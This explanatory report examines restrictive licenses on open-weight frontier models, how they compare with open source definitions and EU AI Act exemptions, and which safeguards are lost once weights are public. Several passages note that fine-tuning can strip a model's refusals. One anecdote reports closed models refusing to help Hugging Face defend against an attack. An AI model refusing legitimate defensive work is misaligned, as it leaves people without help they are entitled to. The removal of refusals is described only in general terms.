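# Restrictive Licenses and the Responsible Open Release of Frontier AI Models

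## What does a developer release when it publishes a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model that the public can download and run without going through the company that made it. The download consists mainly of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Many developers publish weights under standard software licenses that allow nearly any use. Others write their own licenses, which let anyone download the model but restrict who may use it, for what purpose, at what scale, or how they may pass it on. Several of the most capable open-weight models of 2026 came out under restrictive licenses like these, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo. People disagree about whether such releases are open source and whether a careful developer would publish models near the frontier (the highest capability available at the time)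 at all, and both disputes depend on what the download contains.

### From weights to a working model

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and weights, which are the numbers those operations use. To run the model, software splits the user's text into short pieces called tokens, converts them into numbers and processes those numbers layer by layer, multiplying them by the weights. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights come from training, in which the developer runs the model on an enormous quantity of text and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next token more probable.

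The files are large. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which is slightly more than half a byte per weight. Muse Spark Open is smaller. It has 816 billion weights and uses only 42 billion of them to produce any one token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. K3, as Moonshot published it, would not fit in their combined memory. Someone without the hardware can use an open-weight model by paying a hosting provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access. On the day K3 was released, seven providers were already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter (Willison, 2026).

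Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost, to change the model's behavior. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, lists the adaptation of models to neglected languages and specialist professions among the main benefits of open weights. It also notes that the same technique can remove a model's trained refusals, and that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens them by accident. Other ways to alter a model include quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory; pruning, which deletes some weights; and merging, which combines the weights of several models. Each method produces a derivative model that its maker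 can publish. A user with no technical skill can therefore get a model without a safeguard if someone else has removed it and posted the result.

### What else may come with the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights usually also releases configuration files and the code for running the model, since the weights are of little use without them. OpenMDW (2026), a Linux Foundation project that maintains a license for AI models, lists architecture, weights, software, configuration, documentation, evaluation materials and training data among the things a model distribution can include. The developer decides whether to release each one. Moonshot AI's license for K3 covers weights, configuration, documentation and code for running and training the model, but does not mention training data.

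Developers withhold training data more than anything else. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI calls for. An outsider who has the weights but neither the data nor the training code can run, test and alter the model, but cannot rebuild it from the beginning or check what went into it. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) therefore keeps the term "open source" for models such as OLMo, whose makers also published data and code. Lambert places NVIDIA's Nemotron models somewhere in between, because NVIDIA releases much of its data but not all.

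### Access through a service compared with a download

The public can use models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra only as a service. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents, and users send requests through an app or through an API, an interface that lets other programs send them. The developer can therefore inspect any request, refuse it or record who sent it. Tse and colleagues review the usual safety measures and find that most of them depend on the developer's ability to do this.

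| Control | With the developer's own service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The company can refuse an account to anyone it cannot identify or does not trust. | Ends. A person with a copy needs no account. |
| Filters on requests and answers | Separate software blocks dangerous exchanges. | Ends, unless whoever runs the copy chooses to add a filter. |
| Monitoring | The company can look for patterns of abuse and trace them to a customer. | Ends. The developer cannot see what private copies do. |
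| Account bans and rate limits | The company can cut off or slow down an abuser. | Ends. There is nothing to cut off. |
| Fixes and rollback | The company replaces the model for all users at once. | A fix reaches only those who choose to install it. |
| Withdrawal | The company switches the model off. | The developer can delete its own download page, but existing copies keep working. |
| Safety training | The model refuses some requests because its training taught it to. | Continues, because it is part of the weights, but users can train it away. |

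Hosting providers complicate the middle of this table. A company that sells access to K3 can check identities, filter and monitor just as Moonshot can on its own platform, and many customers will use the model only through such providers. But the developer cannot count on these safeguards, because a provider may run looser checks than the developer would, and a determined abuser can avoid providers by running a private copy.

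Hosting a model doesn't give its developer complete control either. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Tse and colleagues note that this too can override its safeguards. Customers can also collect a hosted model's answers in bulk and train their own model on them, which is called distillation. Developers mostly try to prevent this through their terms of service. But the developer of a hosted model can still respond after something goes wrong, including by disabling the model for everyone, which is impossible once other people have downloaded the weights. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users after a US export control order, according to the news report *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026).

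The developer's loss of control also attracts many users. When Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, it reported that customers want to run models on their own hardware and customize them with their own data. A hospital or ministry that cannot send records to an outside company has reason to prefer a copy that no outside company can monitor. Security is another argument for open weights. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, recounts how Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, sought help from leading closed models while under attack. The models refused because of their safeguards, so Hugging Face defended itself with one of Z.ai's open-weight GLM models.

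### Why a release cannot be undone

A downloaded model is a complete working copy. It does not need a password from the developer or a connection to the developer's servers, and anyone holding the files could remove such a requirement if it were built in. Copies spread to other websites, company networks and derivative models that may carry different names. Tse and colleagues describe release as one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one.

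A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, which makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose that, six months after publication, researchers find a way to get dangerous help from a model that its developer had judged safe. If the developer offers the model only as a service, it can add a filter that afternoon. If the weights are public, it can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but those who wanted the dangerous help will keep the old one. New license terms don't apply to earlier releases either, so Moonshot's stricter license for K3 doesn't affect existing copies of its predecessor, K2. The developer therefore needs evidence for its decision before it releases the weights, and it can gather some of that evidence by first offering the model as a service. Interconnected reported that K3 debuted on Moonshot's own platform on July 16 and that the weights followed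 on July 27. Z.ai took longer with GLM-5.3, giving it first to vetted security partners, then offering wider access, and finally publishing the weights.

### Technical controls, licenses and acceptable use policies

"Restrictions" on a model can mean technical controls, licenses, or acceptable use policies. A technical control, such as a filter that blocks requests or training that leads the model to refuse them, makes an act hard. A license sets out what the developer permits. A person who goes beyond it may face a legal claim, but the license does not make the act itself any harder. An acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses and binds users only when a license or another contract adopts it.

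K3 shows how much the first two can differ. Under its license, a company that sells access to language models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, counting its affiliates, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Nothing in the 1.56 terabytes of released files checks a company's revenue, so the model runs identically for a provider that signed the agreement and one that ignored the requirement. Moonshot would have to take legal action against the second.

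When a company offers a model as a service, the distinction between forbidding a use and preventing it hardly matters in practice, because the company can do both. It can prohibit writing malware, monitor for it, and close the account of a customer who tries. Once the company publishes the weights, it can still set rules but can no longer enforce them by cutting off access. Whether the rules still have any force is partly a legal question, and Lambert observes that much of this licensing remains untested in court.

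### Who publishes open weights, and on what terms

In early December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the strongest from an American developer was Ergo, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compared scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best closed models were some months ahead of both. Other leading publishers include Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China; Meta, NVIDIA and Thinking Machines in the United States; and Mistral in France. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Chinese models have the larger share of use, at least on OpenRouter, where Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August were open-weight and that Chinese developers had built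 seven of those eight.

A developer's past releases do not reliably predict its next one. OpenAI released GPT-1's weights in 2018, withheld GPT-2's in 2019 over fears of spam and offensive output, and published them nine months later. It kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, then released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Its strongest models have stayed closed. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability and that the model required stronger safeguards.

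Meta built its reputation in the field on the open-weight Llama models, which carried a custom license. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta launched their successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. By August the company had changed course again. It announced Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, and Fortune (2026) reported that it planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 too. Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15 under a new Muse Model License. Its more advanced Muse Wonder remains proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

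Moonshot tightened its license terms but kept publishing its weights. It released K2 in July 2025 under the permissive MIT license with one added condition, which required very large commercial products to display the model's name. K3's license kept that condition and added the one for hosting businesses. Alibaba, by contrast, partly opened Qwen 3.8-Max, which it had first kept closed. RedMonk reports that the company then published a version with 27 billion weights under Apache 2.0 and one with 2.4 trillion under a license that restricts commercial use. Commercial motives explain much of this better than safety does. RedMonk similarly argues that safety reviews once caused most delays between announcing a model and publishing its weights, but that business reasons now more often cause them.

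### Open source and responsible are separate questions

To decide whether a release is open source, one compares its license and the parts the developer supplied with a definition of open source. *Amazon Ergo* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, does this for Ergo and concludes that its license is generous but not open source. Amazon itself calls the model "open-weights", and Willison credits Moonshot for using the same careful wording about K3.

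Whether a developer took due care depends on what it tested before publishing, whether the tests allowed for users who would alter the model, and what it did about the results, not on its license. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open treats safety and licensing separately. The safety section describes extra safety training and an evaluation against the company's own thresholds for release, while the license section covers only commercial terms. A developer could run the same tests and publish under the MIT license, or skip them and attach a much stricter license. The K3 license has conditions about revenue and branding and a general duty to obey the law, but none of these terms shows whether Moonshot examined how the model could be misused.

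## Is a model under a restrictive license open source?

A model under a restrictive license is not open source by the definition that most of the software world uses. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains that definition, and two of its ten clauses forbid the limits on users and uses that restrictive licenses contain. In October 2024 OSI published a separate definition for AI, which keeps those bans and also requires code and information about the training data. Many models under permissive licenses don't meet that definition either. Neither definition is law. European Union law does exempt some models under a "free and open-source license" from certain duties, but its criteria for open source differ from OSI's.

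### What the Open Source Definition forbids

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) requires an open source license to let anyone redistribute the program, modify it and pass on the result. The program must come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. Everyone who receives a copy must get the same rights without signing a further agreement.

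Clause 5 forbids discrimination against "any person or group of persons." OSI's reason is that open projects do best when the widest range of people can contribute. Clause 6 forbids discrimination against fields of endeavor. A license may not prohibit using a program in a business, for example, or for genetic research. According to the annotation, the main purpose of clause 6 was to stop licenses that looked open but excluded commercial users. But its wording is broader and prevents a license from banning any use, including one that nearly everyone would condemn.

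The definition allows some conditions. A license may require a modified version to carry a different name, or require people who distribute modified versions to use the same license. These conditions govern how people share and label the software, and they apply to everyone. OSI also allows a license to warn users about export controls and remind them to obey, but the license may not include those controls in its terms. A user who breaks an export law can therefore face legal penalties but does not also lose the license.

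### What the definition for AI adds

The source code clause is hard to apply to a model because nobody writes weights by hand. Programmers change a program by editing its source, while people usually change a model by fine-tuning its weights. Changing what the model originally learned requires the training code and the data. OSI addressed this problem with the Open Source AI Definition 1.0. The Digital Insider's *Industry leaders back open-source AI definition* lists its four freedoms: anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes.

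To make those freedoms usable, the developer has to supply the weights, the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and what the Open Source Initiative (OSI) calls data information, a description of where the training data came from and how the developer selected, labeled and processed it. The description must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system" (quoted in InfoQ, 2024). The developer does not have to release data that it cannot share. The second release candidate of OSI's *The Open Source AI Definition* stated that anything called "Open Source weights" must come with the code and data information behind those weights, so a developer cannot avoid the requirement by claiming that only its weights are open source.

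According to slides by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of organizations that manage open source programs, some critics thought the definition too lax. The Free Software Foundation would call an application nonfree if its makers could not release the training data, even if the data were personal medical records, though it added that using such an application "could be ethically excusable." Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy was unsure whether anything short of public training data could protect users' rights and expected a good answer to take a decade. Other critics thought the definition too strict. People had made thousands of derivatives of Meta's Llama models without the training code, and none of the leading commercial releases met the definition.

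The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defended the compromise in its answers on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. It argued that the category would be tiny if open source AI had to be trained only on data that anyone may redistribute. It also argued that data information makes it possible to reproduce a model without obliging the developer to guarantee reproduction, much as the older definition never required a developer to prove that a program could be rebuilt exactly. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* supported the result and described a consensus that training data, code and parameters are the key elements of an AI system.

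The Llama argument is right about fine-tuning, but it doesn't address the freedom to study. Outsiders can't learn from a model's derivatives, however many succeed, whether the model was trained on copyrighted books or on the questions in a benchmark. For a frontier model, checking for such material is probably the main practical use of data information, since very few readers could afford to build the "substantially equivalent system."

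### Testing four invented releases

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights under Apache 2.0, but not the training code or a description of the data. Apache 2.0 excludes no user and no use, and it appears in the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Approved Licenses*. The model still fails the Open Source AI Definition because the code and data description are missing. By OSI's standard, it is therefore not an open-source model, though it can accurately be called "an open-weight model under an open source license."

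Now suppose the license lets anyone use the weights except companies that earn more than a set amount, which need a separate agreement. This fails clause 5 because it gives one group, large companies, fewer rights. It also conflicts with the clause that gives every recipient the same rights without a further license, and with the freedom to use a system without asking permission. The license fails even though nearly every user falls below the limit. Publishing the training data would not help, because the defect is in the license.

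A third developer publishes weights under a license that allows commercial use by companies of any size but forbids a list of harms, such as developing weapons or stalking people. Users must attach the same list when they pass the model on. The list disqualifies the license, however short or carefully chosen it is, because Clause 6 protects every field of endeavor and the AI definition protects use "for any purpose." OSI does not object to requiring users to pass on license terms, since many approved licenses do the same.

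Finally, a release of weights, training code and training data, all under permissive licenses, can meet both definitions. The developer should still explain how it chose and labeled the data, because the data alone does not show this, and it needs the right to license the data. The release could also qualify if the developer kept some of the data private but described it well enough. Neither definition excludes dangerous models, so a model that gives expert help with cyberattacks would be open source if its developer completed all these steps.

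### Is the name worth having?

OSI can defend its refusal to make exceptions without defending harmful uses. A modern product combines components from many suppliers. If each component came with its own list of forbidden purposes, a company would have to interpret every list and comply with all of them. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that custom model licenses often have elaborate use restrictions, some of them well intended, that are hard to interpret. Fontana thinks these restrictions carry a legal risk that a real open source license does not. Even a ban on "military use" that seems clear to its drafter may leave an army hospital unsure whether it can use the model.

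The best-known alternative is the Responsible AI License (RAIL), which permits broad use, forbids listed harms and requires users to pass these restrictions on to later users. Its advocates mostly accept that it is not open source. BigScience, the research collaboration that released the language model BLOOM under such a license in 2022, said that the use restrictions put it outside OSI's definition. They argue that the restrictions matter more than being called open source. A developer who fears misuse might otherwise publish nothing, and a RAIL gives researchers and businesses almost everything an open source license would while putting the developer's objections to harmful uses on record. This argument is good when the developer would otherwise have withheld the model, but much weaker when the developer would have published anyway. It also depends on whether the terms are legally binding.

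OSI and the advocates of RAILs therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both can agree that a license is not open source and still differ about whether a developer should use it. The Free Software Foundation makes a similar distinction in its remark about medical data, where it declines to call an application free but allows that using it might be right. OSI's more direct conflict is with companies that want to restrict use and still call their models open source.

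The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework replaces the yes-or-no question with three tiers based on how complete a release is, as LexBlog explains. The lowest tier covers the model and its basic documentation, the middle one adds training and evaluation code, and the highest adds the data. The tiers distinguish a developer who shares training code from one who shares only weights, which a yes-or-no test does not. But the framework grades how much a developer shares on the assumption that the terms are already open, so it gives little support for calling a model under a restrictive license open. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation group behind the framework, recommends an open license for each part: Apache 2.0 or MIT for code, open data licenses for weights and datasets, and Creative Commons licenses for documents.

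In June 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries published a scale that includes models under restrictive licenses. TechTarget reports that it has four categories: Open Source AI with Open Data, Open Source AI, Open Weights AI, and Weights Available AI. Stephen O'Grady of RedMonk had surveyed 68 models in May. Of the 40 that were not closed, half fell into Open Weights AI, half into Weights Available AI, and none into either open source category. Mozilla similarly found that none of sixteen notable releases supplied the information on training data that OSI asks for.

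Full release is possible, however. Mozilla also describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. A public body with no product to protect can do this more easily than a company. The counts show that well-known developers choose not to meet OSI's standard, but they don't show that meeting it is impossible.

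### OpenMDW and the fight over its approval

The Linux Foundation has also tried to simplify licensing. Its OpenMDW license, first released in 2025, is a single short text that covers whatever a developer chooses to include with a model. Dolan (2026) writes in *For Approval*, the foundation's submission of the license to OSI, that researchers who wanted to follow the Model Openness Framework had struggled to work out which license to use for each part. Existing software licenses might also fail to mention rights that matter for models, such as database rights. Under OpenMDW, users may do as they like with the materials, but they must keep the license and the original notices if they redistribute them. The developer claims no control over what the model produces.

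OpenMDW's website called the license "open source" soon after its release. In *OpenMDW license*, a June 2025 post to an OSI mailing list, Behlendorf (2025) noted that the drafters did not seem to have sought OSI's approval and asked whether anything in the license would prevent it. The Linux Foundation submitted version 1.1 for approval on August 13, 2026. By the end of that month, OpenMDW's own census had found 48 groups of releases under the license, 30 of them NVIDIA's, from a total of 12 publishers.

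Most of the argument that followed was about one sentence in version 1.1, under which people lose their rights under the license if they sue anyone over a claim that the model materials infringe a patent or copyright, unless they are responding to a similar suit. Suppose a programmer who uses a coding model finds that it contains her own open source code, copied without the credit her license requires. If she sues the model's developer, she can no longer use the model under OpenMDW. Pamela Chestek, a lawyer whose objection Dolan quoted in a reply, argued that a developer who only wants to run the model must give up any infringement claim in return, even a fair one. Another participant in the *For Approval* discussion thought the clause could count as discrimination against a group that includes open source developers, and worried that approval would look like siding against them.

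The Linux Foundation points out in its submission that Apache 2.0, which OSI approved long ago, also ends some rights when a user sues over patents. OpenMDW 1.0 did the same, and version 1.1 only adds copyright suits. Since OSI has already accepted a penalty for patent suits, the objection has to be that copyright is different. For open source developers it is, because they enforce their own licenses through copyright. This gives the objection more force than the small change in wording suggests, although it is debatable whether the penalty amounts to "discrimination" under clause 5.

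The reviewers also disagreed about what test a license must pass. In an exchange preserved in a message from Dolan, McCoy Smith wrote that OSI judges AI licenses against both of its definitions. Fontana replied that OSI's review rules also require a license to "provide software freedom," and that a license could fail on this ground without breaking any particular clause. Luis Villa objected that OSI had never defined the phrase, which invited endless argument. The discussion took up most of the 102 messages in the Open Source Initiative's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026), and reviewers were still disputing these points in the last days of August.

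OSI has moved slowly on such licenses before. In the draft minutes of the Open Source Initiative's *2025-12-19 Board Meeting* (2025), the board described the ModelGo licenses as the first "serious" open source AI license it had received. Their author had first submitted them in February 2025. On August 28, 2026, Smith (2026) acknowledged in a message to the author about the third resubmission that the board had still not decided, and attributed part of the delay to the licenses' revisions.

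Approval of OpenMDW would not make the models under it open source, because the license lets developers choose what to share. One reviewer in *For Approval* assumed that no model released under OpenMDW would qualify under the AI definition. This seems too strong, since a developer could release weights, code and data together under the license, but it fits the RedMonk and Mozilla counts as a guess about what most developers will do.

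### Openwashing

Critics use "openwashing" to mean claiming the reputation of open source without giving users what the name promises. TechTarget reports that the G7 framework applies the term to publishers who advertise an Apache 2.0 license while keeping weights, training data or training code private. A company is also openwashing if it calls a model open source when its license excludes large competitors. Moonshot and Amazon are not, because they describe Kimi K3 and Ergo only as open-weight models.

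Some mislabeling is probably carelessness, but users who rely on the label alone can still be wrong about the terms. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* reports that a February 2026 audit by Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues examined models labeled as permissively licensed on Hugging Face and found that 95.8% lacked the license text those licenses require. OpenMDW's census found a model whose page named one license while the file in its repository contained another.

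### Why the label matters in the European Union

In the EU, a mistaken label can have legal consequences. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source license and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need to appoint a representative there. It must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary. According to PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge*, the drafters of OpenMDW intended it to fit the Act's phrase "free and open-source licenses."

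The Act does not adopt OSI's definitions. The European Commission explained its reading in guidelines published in July 2025, which do not bind the EU's courts. Under these guidelines, a license has to let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer may not charge for it. The guidelines rule out terms that limit a model to non-commercial or research use, restrictions that begin once a user reaches a certain scale, and requirements to buy a separate commercial license for particular uses. A revenue limit works in much the same way as the last two, so a license that requires large companies to negotiate their own agreement would very probably not qualify.

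The Commission treats safety terms more leniently. It accepts that a license may restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. The Commission might therefore accept a narrow ban on building biological weapons, though OSI would reject it. A long list of banned uses that also covered vaguely described offensive content would be harder to defend.

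The Commission's test also requires less than OSI's on training data. The table applies both tests to the four invented releases, assuming that the developer charges nothing and publishes the required information about architecture and use.

| Release | OSI's definition for AI | EU relief, if the model poses no systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only, Apache 2.0 | Fails: no training code or data information | Available |
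| Weights with a revenue limit | Fails: some users need permission | Very probably unavailable |
| Weights with a list of forbidden harms | Fails: some purposes are off limits | Depends on how narrow and proportionate the list is |
| Weights, code and data, permissive licenses | Can qualify | Available |

The condition about systemic risk matters most for frontier models. Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities are great enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. A provider of such a model loses the open-source relief, whatever the license. It must still prepare the documentation, and it must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the systemic risks it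 finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order their withdrawal from the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that wrongly treats its license as free and open-source therefore risks a fine for failing to prepare the required documentation. Switching from a license with a revenue limit to Apache 2.0 would not remove any of these duties for a model above the systemic-risk threshold.

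## What do the licenses on leading open-weight models restrict?

The restrictive licenses on leading open-weight models mostly limit companies, especially those that sell access to a model. Under the licenses for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open, some large companies need the developer's approval. Of the three, only Muse Spark Open also comes with a list of forbidden uses. Most other people can use K3 and GLM-5.3 on nearly the same terms as an MIT-licensed model.

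Licenses like these became less common for a while. Brand and Lambert (2026) write in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that many Chinese developers adopted MIT or Apache 2.0 in 2025, after DeepSeek released R1 under MIT. In 2026 the strongest Chinese developers began to add restrictions again, while Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0. Meta's switch covered Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model released in August, according to the software vendor Mixpeek. It did not cover the much larger Muse Spark Open.

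Z.ai and Alibaba also reserve their custom licenses for their largest models. Z.ai's *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash* lists the MIT License for Flash, which has 320 billion weights. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze, also lists MIT for Flash, but a custom license for the full model, which has 753 billion weights. By September 2, users had downloaded Flash almost five times as often as the full model, though its smaller size probably explains more of that than its license does. A developer's largest model is usually both the most valuable to sell and the most capable of harm, so the choice to restrict only the largest models does not alone show whether the developers wanted to protect sales or prevent harm.

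| Model | Who needs the developer's approval | Must products show the model's name? | List of forbidden uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (Apache 2.0) | Nobody | No | No |
| GLM-5.3 | Companies that sell access to models, if their group takes in over $10 billion in twelve months | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models, if their group takes in over $20 million in twelve months | Yes, if the product is very large | No, only a general duty to obey the law |
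| Muse Spark Open | Companies that deploy the model and take in over $20 million a month | Yes | Yes |

### What a permissive license allows

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, which has none of these restrictions. According to IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), the license grants a royalty-free and irrevocable right to copy the material, change it, distribute it and license it to others, along with rights under the contributors' patents. People who redistribute the model must include the license and keep the existing notices. Apache 2.0 sets no limit on users or revenue, doesn't require a product to display the model's name, and allows people to train competing models. A cloud company of any size can sell access to gpt-oss without telling OpenAI. Someone who uses it to write malware may commit a crime but does not break the license.

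### Limits on users and revenue

Meta's Llama license is the best-known example of a restriction based on company size. According to Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's *Open-Access AI* (2024), a company needed Meta's permission to use Llama 3.2 if it had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives the release date as September 25, 2024. The requirement therefore applied to the few companies already above the limit, but not to a startup that passed it a year later. Nobel and colleagues argue that the clause kept Meta in control of any major competitor.

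Newer licenses tend to restrict companies based on revenue, including revenue earned after the model's release. The K3 clause that Willison quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) sets a $20 million limit that includes affiliates' revenue, so a telephone company with a small AI hosting subsidiary would exceed it even if the subsidiary earned almost nothing. The clause covers companies that sell fine-tuning as well as those that sell answers from the model. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. But IntuitionLabs lists exceptions for internal use and for use through Moonshot's own products or certified hosting partners, so a cloud company could give K3 to its own programmers without an agreement.

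The Muse Spark Open limit is twelve times K3's but applies to more kinds of company. According to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, a company that deploys the model and makes more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate license from Meta. This applies even if the company is not a hosting provider. A supermarket chain that large could use the model internally under the standard license but would need Meta's agreement to build it into a shopping app. The chain could build the same app on K3 without an agreement because it does not sell access to models. Meta describes the license as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

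Alibaba's license for Qwen 3.8-Max, its largest Qwen 3.8 model, also has a commercial purpose. RedMonk calls it "source available," a term for material that people can obtain but cannot use freely. An earlier Alibaba license of this kind, for Qwen2.5-72B, required permission for any product or service with more than 100 million monthly users, according to IntuitionLabs. Alibaba then released the next generation, Qwen3, under Apache 2.0 with no such limit, but returned to a custom license for Qwen 3.8-Max. A company that assumes this model has the same terms as an earlier Qwen model could easily be wrong.

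Other licenses exclude commercial users of every size, or everyone in a particular place. Mistral's Non-Production License, introduced in 2024, forbids supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity without a separate license from Mistral. Tencent's Hunyuan license does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta withheld Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU, although both could still use products that other companies had built on the models.

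None of these limits is aimed at harmful use. They apply to companies that run cloud platforms or products with 700 million users, so they would not affect a fraud ring. At most, they improve safety indirectly, because a company that needs a separate agreement has to talk to the developer, which could then insist on identity checks or filters. The K3 clause requires an agreement but does not require it to include any safety terms.

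### Why developers restrict hosting providers

A hosting provider can sell a downloaded model without having paid to train it. Willison noted that when Moonshot released K3's weights, most of the seven providers on OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A provider that owed Moonshot nothing could afford a lower price than Moonshot, which has to recover the cost of training. Lambert says developers use revenue limits to arrange a share of what providers earn from reselling their models.

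Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, said in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away" (quoted by RedMonk). Companies that do give models away often make their money elsewhere. NVIDIA sells the chips that run the models, IBM sells consulting and software, and Google and Meta sell advertising. RedMonk thinks the economics are less certain for startups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which depend on investors. A popular model can bring customers to Alibaba's cloud business, but a permissive license would let rival clouds sell the same model.

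Restrictions also have a downside for the developer. Lambert thinks the license is the thing most likely to hold back Muse Spark Open, and considers complex custom terms an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win users back. A customer whose lawyers dislike the terms can choose one of several strong models available under MIT or Apache 2.0.

### The security review for GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3's license is the only one of these that mentions security as a condition of use. The text follows the MIT license almost word for word, but noze, which read the license file, found one added condition. A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business must pass a security review by Z.ai before it uses GLM-5.3 or a derivative model for any commercial purpose, if the company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. The license defines "Model as a Service" as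 giving other people access to inference (running the model) or fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data.

The definition leaves out businesses that build the model into a specific product feature, such as a button that summarizes an email, and those that only pass requests to a model someone else hosts. As noze points out, the license works like the MIT license for nearly everyone outside the largest cloud companies.

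Brand and Lambert note that the license does not define "affiliates." If a large cloud company owns a third of a hosting startup, for example, it is unclear whether the startup needs the review or can begin selling GLM-5.3 immediately. The Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law defines, so the two versions may cover different companies. The phrase "any commercial purpose" is also broad. Read literally, it would require a cloud company above the limit to undergo the review even to use the model in its own billing software.

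Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. The license requires Z.ai to decide "reasonably," which gives a rejected company some basis for a complaint, but the clause sets no standard, deadline or fee.

Z.ai had a plausible safety reason to add the clause. It reported in the *GLM-5.3* model card that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws "developed faster than we expected" during training. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 and earlier versions under plain MIT, and it delayed the GLM-5.3 weights over cybersecurity risk, according to the news report *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The largest clouds could offer the model to more people than anyone else, and a review could check whether they verify customers, block requests for working attacks and investigate abuse. The definition also fits this purpose, because a customer who controls the inputs can ask for an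 attack and one who controls the training data can fine-tune away the model's refusals, while the user of an email button can do much less.

But the clause exempts every hosting provider below $10 billion, including any that makes no effort to stop abuse. An attacker who can't get an account with a large cloud provider can use an exempt one or download the model. The companies that must pass the review probably already have some of the best security teams in the industry. The license sets no written standard for small providers. If it did, Z.ai could reasonably argue that it lacks the staff to inspect hundreds of them and so reviews only the providers with the most customers.

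Z.ai's clause can be read as a commercial restriction, partly because it is nearly identical to one in K3's license, which came out about a month earlier. Z.ai's version raises the threshold from $20 million to $10 billion and requires a security review instead of a separate agreement. Z.ai sells access to GLM-5.3 itself, so the clause gives it some control over whether its largest potential competitors may sell the same model. It could delay a review or ask for concessions. An American cloud company might also decide not to offer the model rather than show a Chinese developer how its systems work, especially since the White House floated a ban in July on US companies using Chinese models, as RedMonk recounts.

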